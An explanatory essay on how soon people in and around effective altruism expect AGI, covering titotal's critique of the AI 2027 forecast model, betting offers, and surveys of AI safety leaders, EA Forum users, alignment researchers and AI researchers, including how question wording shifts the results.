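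The model forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version extended METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, until they reached a threshold. Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold at tasks that take a person 1.5 months and Eli Lifland at tasks that take ten years. Each gave roughly a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, titotal derived the equation for this curve:

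horizon after t months = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

After 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The first 20 doublings take about 40 months, and all later ones fit into the remaining five or six. The starting point therefore has little effect. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

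A curve can behave absurdly in the long run and still be a fair approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts. The more serious problem is that METR's 11 data points couldn't show which curve was right. titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each, and they matched the past almost equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust, without endorsing any of them:

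| Assumption about progress | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth that speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
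| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal also found that the model contradicted its own authors. It adds a speed-up for AI's help with research, and running that part backwards implies that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was between 3% and 30%. In a second version of the model, the write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

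Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted several corrections, including that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. But he defended the superexponential curve, arguing that longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills, so going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one day to ten. titotal doubts this, because an amateur with tutorials can often manage a week-long job, while a year-long one takes years of experience. Lifland added that even without the built-in acceleration, the model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

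They also disagreed about what a model is for. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that "vibes" plus a model are better than vibes alone. It compares the exercise to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict a war but leave the players better prepared. titotal worried that people were basing life decisions on a shaky model that looked rigorous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, traces much of the dispute to how closely a model must match past data, and thinks titotal's standard is sometimes too strict. But a closer match would not have settled the dispute, because titotal's two fitted curves matched the past data equally well and still gave very different forecasts.

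By late 2026 the two fastest curves in the table had proved wrong, since even at 50% reliability the best models could only complete tasks that take people about a working week. Between August 2025 and November 2026 METR's time horizons doubled at close to the 2024–25 pace, though the comparison is inexact because METR changed its tasks. A steady trend could still speed up or level off.

The modellers have also conceded some points on method. Lifland now says he was right to trust his own median of 2030 for a superhuman coder over the model's December 2028. The AI Futures Project also reduced the problem that titotal had identified by relying less on time horizons. Extending the time horizon from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten-year threshold takes about 16 doublings, and small differences between curves become enormous over that many. Kokotajlo's forecast from coding uplift needs only about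 four doublings, though uplift is harder to measure.

titotal had shown that the model gave little reason to believe its dates, but they could still have turned out roughly right. The group's August 2026 review put real progress at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

### Profits and share prices

If AI were close to doing most human work, employers should already be gaining a great deal from it. In late 2025 Bouchard argued that they weren't gaining much, that AI companies were in a bubble, and that the bubble's collapse should make EA rethink its belief in early AGI. Bouchard's test is whether businesses that pay for AI earn more profit as a result. Revenue at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't count, because customers may be paying for entertainment or experiments. Fodor cites a large Danish survey of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, which found that AI had changed their earnings and hours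 by less than 1%.

Sales have grown enormously since then, and it is now hard to argue that AI has little practical use for businesses. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project also found that the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This suggests that benchmark scores reflect something customers value, although any two quantities that rise quickly over time will correlate fairly well, whatever the cause.

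AI sales don't show that customers make more profit, but profit is a poor test of usefulness. If every accounting firm adopts the same tool and halves its costs, competition will push prices down and the firms' clients will get most of the benefit. Productivity across the economy is a better measure, though it can take decades to rise after a new technology arrives, as it did with electricity. Weak economic data in 2025 was therefore good evidence that AI was not yet replacing most workers, but much weaker evidence about what AI would be able to do in 2032.

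Bouchard also argues from share prices. In the analysts' reports Bouchard found, even the optimists expected AI to be a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the internet, with better spreadsheets, online shopping and customer service. One commenter pointed out that such tools could justify high valuations without any prospect of AGI, so high share prices are not evidence that investors expect it. Investors' doubts are some evidence that AGI is not near, since investors lose money when they are wrong. But they had no more experience of AGI than anyone else, and may not plan for an event that could make ordinary investments meaningless.

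A crash would not settle the question either. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet still transformed commerce. Investors can lose heavily on a technology that works if they pay too much for it too early. Bouchard gave no date for the crash, suggesting it might take anywhere from six months to three years or more.

Bouchard also saw a warning in how forecasts kept moving later. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, and *AI 2027* pushed its dates back too. Bouchard joked that at this rate the forecast for AGI would be 2057 by the time 2033 arrived. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have since reversed direction. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, and both moved their estimates earlier again in later updates.

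### How the belief spreads

Bouchard describes people who promote early dates for AGI as an insular subculture that reinforces its own ideas and tolerates little disagreement. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, made a more careful version of this argument in 2023. His essay is mainly about existential risk, but he also wrote that he did not think early AGI was particularly likely.

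Sempere's main concern is a selection effect on arguments. A small and intelligent community has spent years developing the case for worrying about AGI, and nobody has put the same effort into the case against. People who find the idea absurd when they first hear it usually move on, so those who stay to argue are mostly believers, with an answer ready for each newcomer's objection. Sempere quotes a discussion among Samotsvety's forecasters that compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders greatly outnumber full-time critics and so tend to win the debates. The defenders may still be right, but winning debates is much weaker evidence of that than it seems to insiders.

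Sempere also suspects social pressure. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety groups are based, often become more worried about AI. He notes that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them receptive to unusual beliefs, true or not. He quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, who wrote that the workshops had a partly hidden aim of making people afraid of AI. A commenter who had attended two of the workshops replied that neither seemed dishonest.

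The same commenter thought social pressure outside the community was stronger and pushed in the opposite direction, because AI overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction and most people feel foolish taking it seriously. The commenter also argued that the field is old enough for people to have found most of the good objections. Someone who works for 80,000 Hours said they already discounted the most worried experts' estimates for reasons like Sempere's, but added that if everyone does this, the experts have an incentive to exaggerate.

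Sceptics of near-term AGI get at least some hearing within EA. The EA Forum has a page, *Skepticism about near-term AGI*, that collects their posts. Readers gave titotal's critique a high score, and the people it criticised paid titotal for it and changed their work. But a forum can welcome criticism without persuading the people who make decisions about grants and careers to change course.

Sempere's argument shows that agreement within the community is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who reached their views independently. If a hundred people have all been convinced by the same three essays, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the essays. The argument can't show that AGI is far away, because true beliefs also spread through friends and workshops. If people in this community were talking each other into early dates, their past predictions of AI progress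 should usually have been too fast. *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast, but Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were too slow, in mathematics by a wide margin. This record is short, and it doesn't show a consistent bias towards predicting progress that is too fast.

### The $10,000 bet

Vasco Grilo, another sceptic on the EA Forum, has tried to test whether people believe their own forecasts by asking them to bet. In January 2025 he offered to bet $10,000, adjusted for inflation, that superintelligence would not arrive by the end of 2028. If a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI is resolved by then, he pays the following month; otherwise the other person pays him in January 2029. He had earlier approached several prominent people who worry about AI, without success, and thought the most likely explanation was that people don't really believe in early dates.

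A simpler reason for many people who expect AGI soon to decline the bet is that its deadline is too early for them. Someone with a median of 2031 for AGI should expect to lose a bet on superintelligence by 2028. Grilo is willing to negotiate a later date.

A commenter named Vojta raised a harder problem. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to go badly, and they could not use their winnings if it killed them. Even if they survived, Grilo might be unable to pay, or money might no longer buy anything they care about. If they lost the bet, however, they would pay with money that still had its normal value.

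Grilo accepts that the risk of not being paid matters, and suggests choosing a later date to make up for it. For someone who is certain to pay if they lose, the expected profit as a share of the stake is:

chance of winning × chance of being paid − chance of losing

He gives the example of someone with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid if they win. Their expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, or 8% of the stake ($800). With a deadline at their median date, they would have only a 50% chance of winning and would expect to lose $1,000.

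This calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable either way. If a dollar after superintelligence is worth less than about 83 cents to the winner, the $800 profit disappears. The table shows how quickly the result changes when a dollar keeps only half its value, assuming an 80% chance of payment throughout:

| Chance of superintelligence by the deadline | Value of a dollar afterwards | Expected profit on $10,000 |
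|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 | −$1,000 |
| 60% | $1.00 | $800 |
| 60% | $0.50 | −$1,600 |
| 75% | $0.50 | $500 |

A later deadline doesn't fix the problem for someone who thinks that money will be almost worthless after superintelligence, or that Grilo will almost certainly not pay. Grilo concedes this for people who are pessimistic enough about payment.

The Metaculus question adds another risk. It concerns the time between "weak AGI" and superintelligence, and one commenter considers its definition of weak AGI too vague, so Metaculus might declare the result ambiguous even if superintelligence arrives. Grilo regards this as neutral because nobody would pay. But an ambiguous result is most likely when something resembling superintelligence has appeared, so it would mostly cancel bets that the believer was about to win.

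Other people questioned whether the bet was a good use of money. One asked why anyone worried about AI would stake $10,000 on a forum bet when they could donate it to AI safety now. Grilo answered that the bet moves donations from the loser's favourite causes to the winner's, and that donors should already spread their money so that it does equal good in every year. That is a reasonable ideal, but someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 may think a donation could affect the outcome in 2025 but not afterwards.

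Vojta suggested that Grilo pay first. The believer would receive $10,000 immediately and return it with an agreed extra sum if superintelligence had not arrived by January 2029. Vojta would refuse to pay an extra $10,000 but would start to consider an extra $5,000. If the extra sum were $10,000, someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by then would expect to repay 40% of $20,000, or $8,000, after receiving $10,000. Ignoring interest, the bet would be profitable for anyone who puts the chance above 50%, or above a third if the extra sum were $5,000, even if money becomes worthless after superintelligence.

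Grilo said he had already made one bet like this. Someone who believes AGI is near reveals very little by refusing his original offer, because there are good reasons to refuse it whatever date they expect. Refusing to be paid first reveals more if they claim a probability well above 50%, though they may just not want to risk owing $20,000 in 2029.

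## How confident people in and around effective altruism are that AGI is near

The best evidence about timelines in and around EA comes from asking people when they expect AGI, since turning down a bet reveals little about what someone believes. Several small surveys have done this since 2024, though none used a random sample of the movement. In the most recent, nearly three-quarters of a group of AI safety leaders thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2035, but fewer than a quarter thought so for 2030. Users of the movement's main online forum gave somewhat later dates. A 2024 survey suggests that AI safety researchers think their colleagues expect AGI sooner than those colleagues do.

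### Leaders at the 2026 summit

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) announced the 2023 summit for professionals who work on existential risk directly or in supporting roles such as grantmaking. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees of that year's summit about AGI, existential risk and spending priorities, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

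They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, as in Grace and colleagues' survey. This definition is demanding because it covers physical work. One respondent pointed out that more than 10% of jobs, such as building work, cutting hair and serving in restaurants, need something like a human body. Another expected robotics to delay AGI, and would have given dates one to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer.

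| | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 48 | 59 |
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
| Mean answer | 2030 | 2034 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Earliest and latest answers | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

Of the respondents, 73% gave AGI at least an even chance by the end of 2035, so they hold an imminence belief. The other 16 did not, even though they had been invited to a meeting about existential risk where most of the discussion concerned AI. Only 22%, or 13 people, gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, although "AGI by 2030" is often taken to be the standard view among people who worry about AI. Still, at least half of those who answered the second question gave AGI a 25% chance or more by 2030.

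Respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median risk estimate was 25%. The correlation between risk estimates and AGI dates was weak (−0.25), with differences in dates accounting for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The two groups also differed over how much to spend on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

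### From two dates to a yearly chance

The two medians give a rough idea of how likely respondents thought AGI was in any particular year. Suppose the chance stays constant within each period, and count four years from early 2026 to 2030 and three more to 2033. The yearly chance, if AGI has not already arrived, is then:

2026 to 2030: 1 − 0.75^(1/4) ≈ 7%

2030 to 2033: 1 − (0.50 / 0.75)^(1/3) ≈ 13%

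The first line follows from a 75% chance of reaching 2030 without AGI. That chance falls to 50% by 2033, so if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, there is a one-in-three chance that it arrives in the next three years. If respondents took "2030" to mean the end of the year, the first figure is closer to 6%.

Someone with exactly these beliefs would put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 13%, and the chance of reaching 2033 without it at about 50%. Their estimate of the yearly chance would rise as time passed without AGI. Chloe, the imaginary forecaster who thinks present methods will either succeed soon or stall, instead lowers her yearly estimate to about 4% after 2030.

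The organisers didn't ask respondents when the chance of AGI would reach 75%, so the survey can't show what they expect if 2033 passes without AGI. If the yearly chance stayed at 13% after 2033, the total chance of AGI by 2040 would be about 81%. If it fell to 4%, like Chloe's, the total would be about 62%.

These yearly chances also come from two group medians, which need not match anyone's view. For example, three people might give 25% dates of 2027, 2030 and 2032 and, in the same order, 50% dates of 2033, 2031 and 2045. Their medians would be 2030 and 2033, the same as at the summit and three years apart, but the individual gaps would be six years, one year and thirteen years. A further problem is that 11 people at the summit answered only one of the two questions.

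Respondents may each have been unsure of their 50% date, even though half of those dates fall within a five-year span. On the EA Forum, one commenter contrasted the survey with the AI Futures Project's forecasts from January 2026, in which Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for artificial superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195 and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Another replied that these intervals measure one person's uncertainty, not the differences between people's medians.

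### Who the summit left out

Of the objections to the sample, titotal's most clearly suggests that a survey of everyone with expertise in the risks of AI would probably produce later dates. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to become AI safety professionals, and titotal argues that the same self-selection applies to the field's leaders. Many people who worry about the present harms of AI but don't expect AGI soon call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

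Another critic on the EA Forum thought the organisers had also selected for a particular set of views within AI safety, which the critic associated with Constellation and Trajan House, shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and disliked that organisers invite people who broadly agree, give them memos by prominent members of the same circle, poll them, and then present the results as what leaders believe.

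One of the organisers accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, and would have thought about these questions long before. The complaint about the memos is mainly about spending, because those memos argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. It gives little reason to think that anyone changed their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

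Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this reply missed the point, because other groups also care about existential risk. He listed the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations; the campaigners of Pause AI; academic machine-learning researchers; people who study safety as a social and political problem involving many AI systems; and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of these groups were decently represented at the summit. Ngo was more concerned about individuals, because he thinks each group has only a few real thought leaders and averaging across such a large gathering hides their views. He would judge the summit by whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that it would get a middling score.

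Ngo's objection changes whose opinion the median represents, but it doesn't imply that the true dates are later. Academics would probably have added some late dates, while people from Anthropic or MIRI might not have.

By a rough calculation, if the critic's 30% is a share of people and only half of the missing 70% would give AGI an even chance by 2035, the overall figure would fall from 73% to 57%. If only a quarter of them would, it would fall to 39%, no longer a majority. The finding that most leaders don't give AGI an even chance by 2030 is safer, since it would be wrong only if the missing people expected AGI considerably sooner than those who took part.

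The organisers acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented adds bias, and they gave no response rate. Even a random sample of 59 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the 73% figure.

The respondents' close ties also make their agreement weaker evidence, for the reasons Sempere gave. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, donors with strong links to EA fund much of the field, and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area and London often work, live and socialise with one another, largely outside academia. That separation from academia could also bias other surveys towards later dates. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel they have no time to stand around writing. Surveyors who find AI researchers through their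 conference papers will tend to miss such people, just as the summit's organisers missed many who expect AGI much later.

### What EA Forum users expect

In the second half of 2025, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* invited all EA Forum users to choose the year by which they thought there was an even chance that AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median was 2035, and about 15% of voters chose 2030 or earlier. The poll offered only 21 options, with none between 2032 and 2035, so someone whose answer was 2033 had to round it. The organiser estimated that the median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale.

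This is only a year later than the summit's median, but the summit used a stricter definition of AGI. Its definition included physical jobs and required machines to be cheaper than people, while the poll asked only about intellectual tasks and set no cost limit. If other attendees would also have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work, the summit's median for that would be between 2030 and 2032. On a similar definition, the leaders therefore probably expected AGI two to four years earlier than Forum users did.

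The poll is much weaker evidence than its precise medians suggest. The organiser's published results omit the number of voters, and a companion poll on pausing AI received only 39 votes. Voters chose whether to take part, and the organiser suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to do so and expected AGI sooner than other members. If so, the median is later than 2035 for EA as a whole and earlier than 2035 for members who work on AI safety.

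The median also leaves out sceptics who rule out AGI by 2035 but decline to name a median year, as one commenter did. It does count people who think AGI is impossible, because voters could choose "never".

The organiser compared the results with a 2023 survey of users of LessWrong, a neighbouring site popular with AI safety researchers. Their median for AGI was 2030, five years earlier than the Forum's. Their median for the "singularity", a loosely defined point of explosive change, was 2040, slightly later than the Forum's 2038.5. LessWrong users therefore expected AGI sooner but a longer wait between AGI and the singularity.

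A third question in the Forum poll asked when the world would "get crazy", for example through mass unemployment or widespread political unrest. Comparing the median answers misleadingly suggested that voters expected this about a year after AGI, but when the organiser matched each voter's two answers, the typical gap was about three years.

The answers to an earlier Forum poll are almost impossible to interpret because its definition of AGI was badly chosen. Tremlett (2025), in *Three polls*, asked users in April 2025 whether AGI by 2028 was more likely than not. The criteria came from a Metaculus question about "weak" AGI, which required a system to pass a demanding Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours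 of play. One commenter would not have been surprised if AI had already met all of these criteria.

Michael Dickens voted without reading the criteria. He had in mind an AI that can do pretty much any intellectual task an average person can, and gave it perhaps a 40% chance by 2028. On the Metaculus criteria, he thought 50% was fair and possibly too low. The voting method added to the confusion. Users placed themselves on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", and Dickens chose weak disagreement because 40% is close to 50%. He pointed out that the statement was already about probability, so anyone below 50% should arguably have disagreed completely, whether they gave AGI a 49% chance of arriving by 2028 or were certain it wouldn't. Tremlett presented the poll as a "temperature check" and said the scale was not ideal for forecasts.

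Some people near EA expect AGI earlier than the summit's attendees or Forum users do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters of the group thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes them as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community.

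The group's median predictions of 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that people in this community routinely exaggerate AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, because predicting next year's test scores is far easier than predicting when machines will be able to do every job.

### What AI safety researchers think their colleagues believe

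People's timelines depend partly on what they think others expect, and they may be wrong about that. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research (work on making AI act as people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who work on other things. To find out how well the alignment community knows its own views, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*) asked the researchers to rate their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale, and then to predict how the community as a whole would respond.

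One statement was that AGI would arrive within five years, which then meant by 2029. Most of the researchers did not agree, but they wrongly predicted that their colleagues would. They made the same mistake about superintelligence.

Berg and colleagues conclude from this that alignment researchers think AGI is more than five years away, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2029 is unsure whether it will arrive by then, and might well choose the middle of the scale. Someone whose median estimate is 2031 would disagree with the statement but still think AGI is imminent. The result is compatible with early timelines, and it fits the summit survey two years later, in which most respondents also gave AGI less than an even chance by 2030.

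When people's beliefs differ from what they think their community believes, they may be misjudging the community, or they may be judging it correctly but be unusual members of it. AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible one. One respondent had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. They took part largely to earn it the donation, despite doubting whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had mentioned the camp. About 80% of the sample had funding for their alignment work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

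A dispute about AE Studio's other survey centred on whether its sample was unusual. The effective altruists surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that the community would put AI risk at or near the top. On a five-point scale, their average rating for AI risk was 3.84, and their average prediction of the community's rating was 4.43. AE Studio concluded that EA members were less enthusiastic about work on AI risk than they thought other members were.

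A researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs the much larger EA Survey, disagreed. In that survey, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk across the whole community, and animal welfare was well behind both. The more involved people were in EA, the more strongly they favoured AI risk. AE Studio replied that its own sample consisted of highly involved people, who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, so a broader sample might well give different results. But the researcher had also looked separately at more than 500 employees of EA organisations and about 800 people doing direct work, and both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority.

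The wording could explain part of the difference. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and a respondent can call every cause promising. Rethink Priorities asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, so respondents had to choose between causes. "Promising" may also suggest a small field with room to grow, though the Rethink Priorities researcher noted that this description doesn't really fit global health.

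Rethink Priorities has better evidence on what EA members would fund, and AE Studio agreed that Rethink Priorities' results were a better guide for action. If so, AE Studio's respondents may have predicted the community's priorities fairly well, and their own views may have been unusual. We can't infer from either organisation's figures on causes when people expect AGI, because someone can favour work on AI risk with a median AGI date of 2060 or oppose it with a median of 2030.

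The same doubt applies to the result about timelines, but less strongly. The alignment researchers predicted their community's opinions of different research directions very accurately. If they had been a very unusual sample, or generally bad at judging their colleagues, those predictions should have failed too. Something specific to timelines seems to have misled them. One plausible cause is that people who expect AGI very soon have more reason to write about it urgently, so their colleagues hear from them more often than from people whose median estimate is 2040. The confusion may extend beyond timelines, since CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* found that people had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands on several disputed questions.

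People can change what they say about AGI because they misjudge what their colleagues believe, even when they learn nothing new about AI. Suppose every researcher in a group privately expects AGI in 2036 but thinks the others expect it in 2028. If they all respect their colleagues' judgement and split the difference, they will all say 2032. A newcomer who asks around will find everyone agreeing on a date four years earlier than anyone's own reasoning supported, and might abandon a doctorate because of it. Someone who expects a later date might keep quiet, which would make the error harder to discover.

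This gives some support to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI*, an EA Forum post that urges effective altruists to worry about echo chambers and predicts that many will regret the movement's shift towards AGI. But AE Studio's result also shows that not everyone in the community expects AGI almost immediately, since most of the researchers did not.

The misperception could also leave people less prepared if AGI arrives early. A funder who thinks the whole field is already working to a 2029 deadline will see little need to pay for more projects that could deliver results by then. If most researchers are actually planning for a later date, those projects may be badly neglected. AE Studio similarly suggested funding some faster research programmes in case AGI comes within five years, even though most of the researchers it surveyed did not expect that.

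## What AI researchers, forecasters and the public believe, and how wording affects it

Most surveys outside EA give later dates for AGI than the early 2030s favoured by AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, defined somewhat differently. The apparent gap is about 15 years, but the figures depend heavily on wording. The researchers' date becomes 2116 if the question is about occupations instead of tasks, and it moves by 17 years depending on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. Wording and timing could explain nearly all of the gap between EA and AI researchers, but about ten years of the gap between EA and the 2026 panel is probably real disagreement.

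### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, came out in October 2025, but the opinions in it date from less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

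Some respondents estimated the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when labour would be fully automated, which sets the same standard for every occupation. Their combined estimate was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

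These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. As *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* points out, the date for all tasks should therefore be no earlier than the date for all occupations. But the forecast date for all tasks was 69 years earlier, and it was also more than 60 years earlier in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

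Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the results, but both AI Impacts questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored the instruction, since it is hard to picture a world with no human nurses or judges and not think about whether anyone would want it.

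The questions also differed in other ways. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This would have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, but few people can have thought a disruption likely enough to add decades to their forecasts.

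The word "task" may also suggest something small. The survey asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone might imagine a machine taking a patient's history, changing a dressing and writing up the notes without imagining a machine doing a nurse's whole job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the discrepancy.

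### A date for a probability, or a probability for a date

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach each one. The other half received three periods and supplied the chance of HLMI within each. Both forms ask about the same beliefs, so the answers should match. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any processing:

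| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People who gave dates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. After AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, the figures were 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

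The same thing happened with single occupations. When people gave a probability that retail sales would be automated by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those who gave dates instead, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

One possible reason is that someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% almost has to assume that AI will eventually reach the milestone, while someone asked for the chance within ten years can answer 0%. That would explain the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show which form of the question gets closer to what people believe. Many respondents may have had no settled belief to measure.

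Wording can distort estimates of other rare or unfamiliar events even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. A doubling of the expected wait for HLMI is modest by comparison, but it is still as large as the gap the surveys are supposed to measure.

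### What happens when the answers are combined

Adamczewski thinks people should treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and combine the answers with equal weight. To produce a single forecast, he also takes the median of respondents' probabilities for each year, whereas AI Impacts took the mean.

The choice between the average and the median matters because the answers are lopsided. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 80%. The average is about 18% and the median is 2%. The average is a reasonable way to pool evidence if the fifth researcher might know something the others don't, but it poorly describes what a typical researcher thinks.

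| How the answers are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 for occupations comes from Adamczewski's recalculation and differs slightly from the published 2116. He recommends reporting the result as a range, with full automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Compared with the familiar 2047, this range makes researchers look far more sceptical about the next 20 years and more confident that automation will arrive by about 2100.

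The combined date of 2073 may be nobody's view if the group asked about tasks and the group asked about occupations believe different things. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the two questions, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. His stronger argument is about how people use the results. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Readers have therefore mostly seen the earlier date, without learning that an almost identical question produced one 69 years later.

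His most useful change is to show how widely researchers differ. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences in wording, but even people who answered the same question disagreed greatly. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so a median between them represents hardly anyone's view.

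### Whether alarmed researchers skewed the survey

Some AI researchers suspect that AI Impacts' results are biased towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their concerns about how the organisation framed its questions and about its funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, and also expect HLMI sooner, researchers as a whole would expect it later than the survey's respondents did.

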